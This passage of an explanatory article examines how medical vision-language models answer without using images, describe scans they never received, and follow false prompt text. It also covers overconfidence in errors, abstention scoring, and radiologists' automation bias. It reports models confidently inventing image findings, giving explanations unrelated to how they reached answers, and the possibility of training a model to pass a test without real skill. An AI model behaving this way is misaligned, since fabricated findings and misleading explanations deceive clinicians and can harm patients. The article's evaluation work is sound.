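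General-purpose models also do well without images. The same team tested four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Lucky guesses account for part of this, since a model that scores 75% on a yes-or-no test with the images would still keep two-thirds of that accuracy by guessing at random without them. The share also varied between models. On 2,000 medical exam questions, the paper's counts imply that Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% without images and 78% with them, so it kept only about half of its accuracy.

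Asadi and colleagues then discarded every exam question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. Only a quarter of the questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. This filter probably removes too many questions. Each question had five options, so even if all three models guessed at random, about half of the questions would be discarded (1 − 0.8³ = 49%), including many that do require the image.

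Memorisation is harder to demonstrate. In *Performance Comparison of Cutting-Edge Large Language Models on the ACR In-Training Examination*, Young, Paloka and colleagues reworded 63 image questions from an exam for radiology trainees. Accuracy was 56.1% on the original questions and 49.2% on the reworded ones, which was not a significant difference. But 63 questions are too few to rule out a real difference, and the team kept the original images, which the models could also have memorised.

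Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training allows all this. Training penalises a model more heavily the less probable it rated the correct answer. Compared with the best model that uses the image, the best model that ignores it pays an extra penalty of only

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H is entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains. If yes and no are equally common answers to a question, the question leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If 95% of the answers are "yes", it leaves 0.29 bits, so using the image can reduce the penalty by 0.29 bits at most. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so a model never learns to object to one.

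### What do models do when there is no image?

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions that assumed an image, such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them without any image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described the non-existent image more than 60% of the time on average. The team calls these descriptions mirages. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described an image in 90% to 100% of cases.

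To simulate a failed upload, the team told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached, when none was, and asked for a diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. It diagnosed disease more often than it answered "normal" or noticed that the image was missing, and its most common diagnoses included heart attack and melanoma. A patient whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore get a diagnosis of skin cancer.

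The diagnosis also depends on who is asking. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) gave three newer models a description of a patient but no image. For a 65-year-old white man with a skin mole, Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma almost every time. For a 32-year-old Black woman asking about her chest X-ray, it diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Some answers included a note in the text that the image was missing but still listed a disease in the separate diagnosis field. Hospital software that reads only that field would record the disease.

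There are signs of improvement. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, replaced 183 scans with a plain grey image. All nine commercial models they tested, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, asked for a better image every time instead of reporting a finding. However, the prompt had offered that option, and a grey square is easier to recognise as a mistake than another patient's scan.

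Ahmed and colleagues trained openly available models to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong. The models gave a mirage on 45% to 88% of such inputs before training and on 3% to 18% afterwards. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, which is the mix-up a hospital would find hardest to notice. The training also made one model wrongly decline valid images, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs.

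### Does the answer change when the image does?

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked openly available models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For the questions about whether a finding was present, they then replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, once with the same correct answer and once with the opposite answer. A model that reads X-rays well should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second.

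LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, answered "yes" every time, whatever the image. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often whether or not the new X-ray reversed the correct answer. Google's Gemma 4 clearly used the image, because it changed 54% of its initially correct answers when the correct answer was reversed and 22% when it wasn't. But it kept the other 46% even though the new X-ray contradicted them. It may have misread those X-rays rather than ignored them, since it was right only 69% of the time even on the original images.

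A text-only version of MedGemma, which received no X-rays, scored 55.3% overall, higher than both LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4. On a subset of 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, mainly by answering "yes". Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Another patient's X-ray differs from the original in countless ways. Gurram and colleagues changed only the lesion. They used software to erase lesions from 219 colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI images and fill the gaps with realistic tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion alone. A model "denies" a lesion if it answers that the lesion is absent or refers the case to someone else. The main measure was

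evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images denied − share of control images denied

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always gives the same answer or merely reacts to signs of editing scores 0. The nine commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They were right on 83% to 89% of the images that still showed a lesion, but they also reported a lesion on 41% to 62% of the images from which the software had erased it.

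A radiologist and a gastroenterologist checked 36 of the erasures and accepted only 20 as free of the finding. On those 20, the models still reported it 43% of the time, so bad editing can't explain the whole result. The wording of the question can't explain it either, because the same models reported no findings on grey images. The models may have reacted to the surrounding tissue, to an instrument in the picture or to traces of the lesion that the specialists missed.

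Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. But it did no better than the original model on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, where each pair came from the same patient and only one frame showed a polyp. A company could therefore train a model to pass the erasure test without making it better at reading real images.

### Does the answer change when only the words change?

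In *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) reworded questions without changing the images. Their benchmark has 29,635 questions about 1,933 frames from gallbladder removals. An original question might ask what the bipolar is doing. Surgeons use this instrument mainly to seal tissue with heat, so its name strongly suggests the answer. The reworded question asks about "the tool" and identifies it by a red box, an arrow, its position or the hand that holds it.

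Without extra training, three of the four models tested scored 0.4 to 3.4 percentage points lower on the reworded questions, and one scored 1.2 points higher. These changes were small, but no model scored above 29% on either version, so the scores had little room to fall. After fine-tuning on the original questions, five models scored between 62% and 78% on those and 3.7 to 8.0 points lower on the reworded ones.

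For some kinds of question, the effect is much larger than these averages. The team also tested one fine-tuned model, LLaVA-OneVision, on the original questions with the images removed.

| What the question asks | Original question, with image | Original question, no image | Reworded question, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the instrument is doing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| Which tissue it is acting on | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

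On questions about what the instrument was doing, the model's score fell 7 points when the image was removed, and 50 points when the image was kept but the question no longer named the instrument. The 50-point drop somewhat overstates the model's reliance on the question's wording, because the reworded question also required it to identify the instrument, and it had trained only on the original wording. Its score of 72.6 without any image is stronger evidence of that reliance. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on questions like these could mistake its use of this shortcut for surgical skill.

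Vu and Balloccu (2026), in *Prompts Without Evidence*, found that just mentioning a brain scan changed the models' answers. They gave 12 openly available models the written records of 1,772 people and asked which of them had depression. Adding MRI material raised the F1 score by up to 0.66, with the largest gains in small models, even though earlier research has not established that brain MRI can diagnose depression on its own.

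Most of the effect appeared even when the models received no scan. Stating that MRI data were available, without supplying any, raised the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 0.15 to 0.73. A false statement about another type of brain scan raised it to 0.70, while a sentence about the weather lowered it to 0.06. The MRI statement alone raised Ministral 3 3B's score from 0.06 to 0.48, a gain of 0.42, compared with the 0.66 gain when it also received MRI material.

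F1 overstates these gains. Mentioning MRI made the small models more likely to diagnose depression in both patients and healthy people. Since 701 of the 1,772 people had depression, answering "depressed" for everyone would give an F1 of 2 × 701 / (2 × 701 + 1,071) = 0.57, which is better than Ministral's 0.48. Larger models changed little, so the result is evidence about small models and F1 more than about GPT or Gemini.

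False clinical information can sway larger models too. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023) retested GPT-4V on 348 cases it had diagnosed correctly from the image alone, this time adding either a false patient history or a wrong suggestion from an "esteemed colleague". In one published example, the model adopted each of four wrong suggestions, and in another it rejected all four. GPT-5.4 tended to accept false premises in Zhao and colleagues' brain-scan test, which suggests that newer models still have this weakness.

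### Can the models see simple things reliably?

A model may also use the image but misread it, even when no medical knowledge is needed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, the chance of getting all four variants right four times each. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. A model that gets a question wrong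 will therefore often repeat the error when asked again.

An AI judge attributed 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning hardly helped on visual tasks. On the strict measure, switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its score on these tasks only from 67% to 70%, compared with a rise from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. GPT-5 also gained almost nothing from extra reasoning on the RadLE radiology cases.

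The 86% doesn't measure how reliably these models read X-rays, because the test had no medical category and the researchers kept only questions that earlier models had sometimes failed. They also didn't test people for consistency. On one question from each group, people were right 90.8% of the time on a single try. The test is relevant to medicine because radiologists and surgeons also need to count, follow a path and recognise partly hidden objects. A model excellent at mathematics can still fail at these tasks, and a few successful trials on a clinician's own cases won't show how often it fails.

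### Does a written explanation show how the model reached its answer?

A detailed description of a scan doesn't prove that the model used the scan. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions that models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. Their text-only model also wrote convincing explanations of X-rays it had never received.

A model can give the right answer with a wrong explanation. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study of clinical image challenges in which more than a third of GPT-4V's correct answers came with a flawed explanation, most often because the model had misread the image. Models can also reason correctly and still answer wrongly. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 errors on simple text tasks, mostly by small models, and in 42 of them the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different one.

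Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't stop false text in the prompt from influencing its diagnosis. In *When Prompts Mislead* (2026), a model detected a coloured mark on all 30 photographs of the retina and located it correctly on 27, so it could extract information from the images. Its diagnoses still shifted towards whatever finding the prompt described, and when it reasoned in steps, its description of the image matched the false text.

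Vu and Balloccu tried to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to stop basing its explanations on MRI findings. Afterwards it never mentioned MRI, and its F1 score with the MRI statement fell from 0.73 to 0.50. They couldn't tell whether the training had removed the habit or only the mentions of MRI. A hospital that checked only the explanations would have assumed the problem was gone.

Explanations are still useful as lists of claims to check. If a model describes a 9-millimetre nodule at the top of the left lung, the radiologist can look there. Whether the nodule exists matters more to the patient than how the model came up with it. Checking these claims doesn't reveal findings the model left out.

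### Don't clinicians rely on the history too?

The models use the patient's history, and they should, because ignoring it would make them less accurate. A radiologist reads the request form because the same grey patch on a chest X-ray is more likely to be pneumonia in a patient with a fever. Likewise, in the earlier head-scan example, a positive result was much more likely to be right in patients who were already more likely to have a bleed.

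According to *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 scored 80.9% on case questions from the New England Journal of Medicine with the images and 67.6% without them. A good score without the image is not always a defect, because the questions included a short history and a good doctor could also solve some of them from that alone, though without claiming to have seen the scan.

Text also sways radiologists more than it should. In the pooled CT figures that Crone and colleagues cite, second readers reported far fewer major discrepancies when they could see the first report. This is a poor defence of the models, though, because a second opinion is valuable only if it can differ from the first.

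A model can reasonably use context that changes the probability of disease, as long as the model still gives a clear image more weight. Age and symptoms usually change that probability, but a statement that an MRI exists does not. Ethnicity can be relevant, since sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans, but it can't justify diagnosing the disease from an X-ray the model never received.

Using relevant context becomes a defect when the model presents it as a finding from the image, because the doctor then counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance of a bleed and writes "suspected bleed" on the request. If a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity reads the scan independently and reports a bleed, the chance rises to 79%. If the model only repeats the doctor's suspicion, the chance is still 30%, but the doctor will believe it is 79%. In the earlier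 example, opening the skull was justified when the chance of a bleed was above 33%, so this mistake could lead to an unnecessary operation.

A clinician can reduce this risk by first asking a neutral question about the image alone, then adding the history and comparing the two answers. If the diagnosis changes, the clinician knows the history changed it and can judge whether it should have. Even if the diagnosis stays the same, the model may have guessed it from the body part and the type of scan.

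## Do the models know when they are wrong?

A model that makes mistakes can still be useful if a radiologist can tell which of its answers need checking. The model could state how confident it is, or it could decline to answer and pass the case to a human, which researchers call abstention. Either way, its confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. In many tests, the difference is too small to be useful.

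### What does "95% confident" mean?

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about scans and gives one of three confidence levels each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 25 points |
| 80% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |

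This model is overconfident at every level. Researchers often summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers at each level. Here it is (100 × 25 + 60 × 20 + 40 × 10) / 200 = 20.5 percentage points.

A well-calibrated model may still not show a radiologist which answers to check. The model in the table is right on 126 of 200 questions, or 63%. If it gave 63% as its confidence on every question, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A hospital could also correct the calibration by reading "95%" as 70%, but the same 30 errors would still be among the most confident answers.

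The AUROC can also measure this sorting, with right and wrong answers in place of scans with and without the disease. The model in the table scores 0.59 when ties count as half, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

When a user asks a chatbot for its confidence, the model generates the number token by token, like the rest of its answer, so the number need not match how often the model is right. Microsoft Research's *Introducing CARE-X* lists the lack of calibrated confidence among the main gaps in current radiology vision-language models.

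### How confident are the models in their mistakes?

*Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) tested six small, openly available models, five general-purpose ones and MedGemma 4B, on 4,032 slices of brain MRI from 250 people. The questions covered the type of scan, the plane of the slice, whether it showed a brain, whether a tumour was visible and on which side. The models were right 51% to 67% of the time. When they were wrong, their average stated confidence was 82% to 97%.

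Gemma 4 12B was the newest and most accurate of the six models, and also the most confident in its mistakes. It was wrong on 33% of the questions it answered, and it stated a confidence of at least 80% for nearly all of those answers. Its average confidence was 97% when it was wrong and, judging by its calibration error, at most about 98% when it was right. A user could not have used its stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. MedGemma was better at detecting tumours than the general-purpose model it came from, but no less confident in its errors.

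In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma 27B and its general-purpose base, Gemma 3 27B, to identify the tissue in 17,184 small microscope images of the bowel. Both models were far too inaccurate to use. MedGemma stated the same confidence for 96% of the images, and its AUROC was 0.50 on one collection and 0.53 on the other. Gemma 3 stated nine different confidence values and reached an AUROC of 0.70.

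MedGemma's confidence became informative when the team used a prompt with step-by-step rules. They had chosen the original prompt for the accuracy of its answers, before looking at confidence. A hospital that rewords its prompt to get better answers could likewise lose a useful confidence signal without noticing.

High confidence also doesn't show that a correct answer came from the right part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the area of each chest X-ray that contained the finding and checked whether the models changed their correct answers. Among the models that used the image at all, average confidence was lower for correct answers that depended on that area than for those that didn't.

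People are overconfident too. גואטה (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*, reports an Israeli study in which professionals reading difficult X-rays were right about 37% of the time, but their confidence was around 80%. So when a radiologist and a model disagree about a hard case, it would be unwise to side with whichever is more confident.

### Do larger models make more confident errors?

Yesil (2026) warned in *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* that larger models, longer inputs and more computing power raise average accuracy but also increase the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence. The article seems to describe Wind and colleagues' text-only study of 34 language models, which doesn't support so strong a claim.

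Wind and colleagues measured confidence by repeating each question and scoring how consistently the model chose the same answer. They called an error dangerously overconfident if it could harm a patient and this score was at least 80%. When the models received only the question, an average of 8.0% of their answers met that definition. The average was 5.7% when passages from a radiology reference were added, and 6.0% when the model's input was filled with as much reference text as it could hold. With a multi-step search it stayed at 8.0%, though the rate rose for 18 of the 34 models. The study can't isolate the effect of model size, because the larger models also differed from the smaller ones in design and training data.

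A better-supported worry is that the models are nearly as confident in their remaining errors as in their right answers. When they received only the question, their average confidence was 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. More accurate models were, if anything, more confident when they were wrong. When the models also received a short explanation by a clinician who knew the correct answer, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1% and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%, but confidence in the remaining high-risk errors was still 85.4%. A hospital that buys a more accurate model will probably have fewer errors to find, but each one may be no easier to find.

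### When should a model decline to answer?

Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low reduces errors only to the extent that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the table answers only when its confidence is 95%, it answers half of the 200 questions, and its error rate falls only from 37% to 30%. Another model might also be right on 126 of the 200 questions, but with 95 of those right answers among its 100 most confident ones. If it answered only those 100 questions, its error rate would fall to 5%. In both cases, somebody still has to read the other 100 scans.

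Models don't abstain reliably even when the image is plainly unsuitable. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also gave their six models 70 images that were either unrelated photographs or pure noise, and the models appropriately declined to answer in 37% to 75% of cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a Qwen model on general questions about images. No set-up closed even half of the gap to expert-level abstention, although the researchers estimated the expert level from other data rather than measuring it.

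The most relevant test in radiology is RadLE 2.0, which the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released in summer 2026. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The models had to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earned full points if it was right and lost the same number if it was wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero.

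The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so its lower score must come from how it assigned its confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led a separate ranking of how well models hand cases over to a radiologist. That ranking combines how reliable a model's own answers are, the share of cases it handles alone and how well it passes on uncertain ones. The openly available and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. According to the lab, several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

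The maximum of 2,000 points for 200 cases implies 10 points per case. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would need about 149 correct answers to score 988.7 and about 138 to score 758. The gap between the radiologists and Claude Fable 5 is therefore equivalent to 11 or 12 correct diagnoses, far less than the gap in the first version of RadLE. Newer models such as GPT-6 and Gemini 4 may narrow it further, and the lab plans to keep adding models.

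The ranking also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose Model A answers all 200 cases and gets 120 right. Model B abstains on 100 cases and gets 80 of the other 100 right. Each right answer earns 10 points.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 5 | 800 | 700 |
| 10 | 400 | 600 |
| 50 | −2,800 | −200 |

Model B scores higher than Model A once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 6.7 points. At a penalty of 50 points, both do worse than a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. The logic for a single case is the same as for the earlier threshold for acting on a finding. If the penalty is L points, answering gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above L / (L + 10), which is 50% when L is 10 and 83% when L is 50.

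Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* weights errors by harm, whereas a single penalty would count confusing two harmless cysts the same as missing a cancer. The models it tests read written summaries of 900 synthetic patients, without images, and flag those who need prompt attention. A model loses 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 for flagging a harmless one, so by the threshold formula it should flag anyone with more than a 1 in 8 chance of serious disease. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5 out of 100, but its lead over four other models, including GPT-6 Astra, was within the margin of error. The company chose the ratio of 7 to 1, and a hospital that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm could get a different ranking from the same answers.

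Scoring "I don't know" as zero also leaves out the answer's effects in practice. In a hospital, it takes up a radiologist's time. For a patient using a chatbot at home, it helps only if the patient then sees a doctor.

### Would asking again, or asking another model, reveal the errors?

The simplest check is to ask the same model several times and distrust answers that vary. Wind and colleagues repeated each question to eight of their language models, usually 20 times, and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0%, and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. Repetition can expose only errors that vary between tries, so answers can all match and still be wrong.

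Varying the prompt is a harder test. Sinhal and colleagues gave MedGemma five versions of the prompt, and agreement among the five answers identified likely errors better than chance in both collections. It also appeared to work better than MedGemma's stated confidence, but in the second collection that advantage was no longer clear once the team accounted for all the images coming from just 25 slides. Consistent answers may also depend little on the image. Sinhal and colleagues cite a study of a medical VLM in which 98.5% of the cases were consistent under rewording but did not rely on the image.

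A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time.

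*Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (Siam, Faruk and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, on 234 chest X-rays. Claude was right on 76.9% of them. The two models agreed on 170 X-rays and were right on 77.6% of those. These counts imply that Claude was also right on 48 of the 64 X-rays where the models disagreed (75%), so agreement was almost no help in telling when Claude was right. Both models also did worse than answering "no" every time, which would have been right on 196 of the 234 X-rays (84%).

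In a second test, with 50 cases, the two models were right 91.3% of the time when they agreed. But Siam and colleagues had added clinical notes generated from the correct labels, so the models could find the answers in the text. Wind and colleagues tested groups of three language models. The models in a group often gave the same wrong answer, and on average the groups did slightly worse than their best member.

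### Can a hospital get a guarantee?

A hospital could also train a separate error detector, a small program that predicts whether a model's answer is right. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) compared nine ways of estimating confidence, including four detectors that use the numbers a model computes internally while it answers. They tested these methods on five openly available general-purpose models and three sets of medical image questions, including SLAKE, which covers X-rays, CT and MRI.

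The detectors were trained on everyday photographs and transferred poorly to medical images. On SLAKE, the best had an AUROC of 0.70. Retraining it on 500 labelled SLAKE questions raised that to 0.84, but a simple program that received only the text of the questions reached 0.79. The retrained detector had apparently learned mostly which kinds of question the models get wrong. That is useful, but it can't help a radiologist decide which answer to trust when a model answers the same question about two X-rays. Such detectors also need access to a model's internal numbers, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

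An error detector only ranks answers by how likely they are to be right. Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers, with a statistical guarantee of how often the list will include the right one. A hospital might collect 99 of its own scans with known diagnoses and give each a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. It uses the 90th-lowest score as a cut-off. For each new scan, the software scores every possible diagnosis in the same way and lists those that score no higher than the cut-off. If the new scan comes from the same mix of patients as the other 99, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, so the list will include that diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

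That guarantee is an average over all patients, so where bleeds are rare, lists that never include "bleed" could still meet it. A very uncertain model can also meet the guarantee by listing every possible diagnosis, which would not be useful.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a related method that accepts answers without review if confidence is above a threshold. The threshold is set so that, with 95% probability, the error rate among accepted answers stays below a chosen limit. When the limit was 20% and the method had 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, half of them used to retrain the detector, the best model could answer 70% of new questions without review. When the limit was 10%, no model could answer more than about 27%. When it was 5%, the top of Brady's range for radiologists' day-to-day error rate, the method could not certify any answers.

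The statistical safeguard is worth having despite these low shares. The error rate on new questions exceeded the 20% limit in 409 of 778 trials when the team simply chose the threshold that looked good enough on the labelled questions, compared with 1 of 210 trials when it used certified thresholds.

The guarantee applies only while new cases resemble the labelled ones. Suppose a hospital certifies that at most 10% of a model's accepted answers are wrong, and that these answers are wrong for 5% of normal scans and 30% of scans with a bleed. If 5% of the accepted scans show a bleed, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%. If the same model is used at a trauma centre where 30% of the accepted scans show a bleed, the rate is 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 30% = 12.5%, which exceeds the certified limit.

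A new scanner or a different style of question can have the same effect. So can an update to the model, because it may change the confidence scores. Yamagishi and colleagues' liver classifier lost 14 percentage points of accuracy at a second hospital, which shows how large such a shift can be. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that the hospital must then label new cases and certify the threshold again. The method gives no warning when the guarantee lapses, so the software would go on accepting answers at the old threshold.

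## Does a clinician's review catch the model's errors?

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong, so hospitals depend on clinicians to find the errors. They assume that a radiologist or surgeon who checks every answer will notice the wrong ones and leave the right ones alone. The error rate that reaches patients depends on how far both assumptions hold:

final error = model error rate × share not caught + model success rate × share wrongly overturned

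Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of scans. If the radiologist catches 70% of its errors and wrongly overturns 1% of its right answers, the final error rate is 10% × 30% + 90% × 1% = 3.9%. If the radiologist catches only half of the errors, it is 5.9%. A radiologist who is wrong on 5% of scans when working alone would therefore make fewer errors with the model in the first case but more in the second. To break even, that radiologist would need to catch 59% of the model's errors, and one who is wrong on only 3% of scans alone would need to catch 79%.

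Overturning even a small share of the model's right answers can raise the final error rate considerably, because a model like this gives nine right answers for every wrong one. If the radiologist overturns 5% of the right answers instead of 1%, the final error rate rises by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2 points if the share of errors caught falls from 70% to 50%.

A more accurate model can also make the reviewer less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which recruiters assessed résumés with the help of AI. Those given high-quality AI read less carefully and did worse than those given deliberately imperfect AI. Suppose a hospital switches to a model that is wrong on only 5% of scans, and its radiologists come to trust it so much that they catch only 20% of its errors. The final error rate is then about 5%, up from 3.9% with the old model.

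### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgement is good reason to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it by deliberately giving 27 radiologists some wrong advice. The radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

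| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, and they rejected about 18% of the right ones. If a model were wrong 10% of the time, those rates would give a final error rate of about 21%, mostly from rejected right suggestions. This figure overstates the problem because the choice between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of opinion.

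The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted. The experiment therefore shows how strongly suggestions influence radiologists, but not whether they would have done better without them. The AI system was also fictitious, and it was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. Users would probably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong that often.

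In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial program that marks suspicious areas. The program had failed to mark 14 of the cancers. The median reader found 71% of those cancers unaided but only 39% with the program.

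The same readers did better with the program than without it on the 14 healthy cases where it raised a false alarm, clearing 39% of them compared with 21% unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one example, a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without the program and two with it. The program had marked three areas on it but scored them at only 10 to 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

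Everyone read without the program first, so the order could explain some of these changes. The researchers also included many of the program's mistakes in the test. In ordinary screening, a program's misses would be much rarer, though a reader who rarely sees one may be even less prepared for it.

False alarms can still mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges that can burst) in 20 scans of the brain's arteries, with and without a commercial program. Half of the scans had at least one false alarm. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely flagged arteries as certainly normal 63% of the time without the program and 23% of the time with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the program, compared with 9 without it. The very experienced readers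 rated the arteries as certainly normal 63% of the time either way.

The program also helped the beginners, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A hospital might accept the extra MRI scans for that improvement, especially on a night when no specialist is available.

In these small studies, experience protected readers from false alarms much better than from omissions, probably because an expert can look at a marked artery and dismiss it, but nothing draws attention to an unmarked tumour. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the program has marked the cancer, but radiologists could miss a cancer elsewhere in the breast, even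 if AI makes them more accurate overall.

People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. Reminding clinicians that a suggestion comes from a machine may therefore do little to stop them from following bad advice.

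### Why can a radiologist with AI do worse than the AI alone?

Two readers with different information should do better together than either alone, but only if they combine what they know correctly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI predictions and the patient's background information improved professional radiologists' performance. The background information did, but the AI predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

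A radiologist who treats the model's prediction as independent when it isn't counts the same evidence twice, as described earlier. If the radiologist's reading and the model's report are both based on the same faint shadow, the report adds no evidence, but the radiologist becomes more certain. The same radiologist can also make the opposite mistake in the same shift, by giving too little weight to the model's report when it does contain something new.

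*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists in this research, who had checked chest X-rays for 15 kinds of finding. Their error rate was 9.91% without AI and 9.39% with it, or about one fewer error in every 190 judgements.

That small average conceals large differences between radiologists. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 of them, who rated the probability of each finding from 0 to 100. With AI, one radiologist's estimates moved 1.4 points closer to the truth on average, and another's moved 1.3 points further away. Neither years of experience, specialising in the chest nor earlier use of AI predicted who would benefit. The AI's accuracy mattered more, since its errors made the radiologists less accurate.

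Martin found that radiologists tended to gain more from AI if they were less accurate on their own and had a realistic idea of their accuracy. The pattern was weaker in some subgroups. If it holds, a hospital can't simply give AI to its weakest radiologists, because those who don't know they are weak may gain little.

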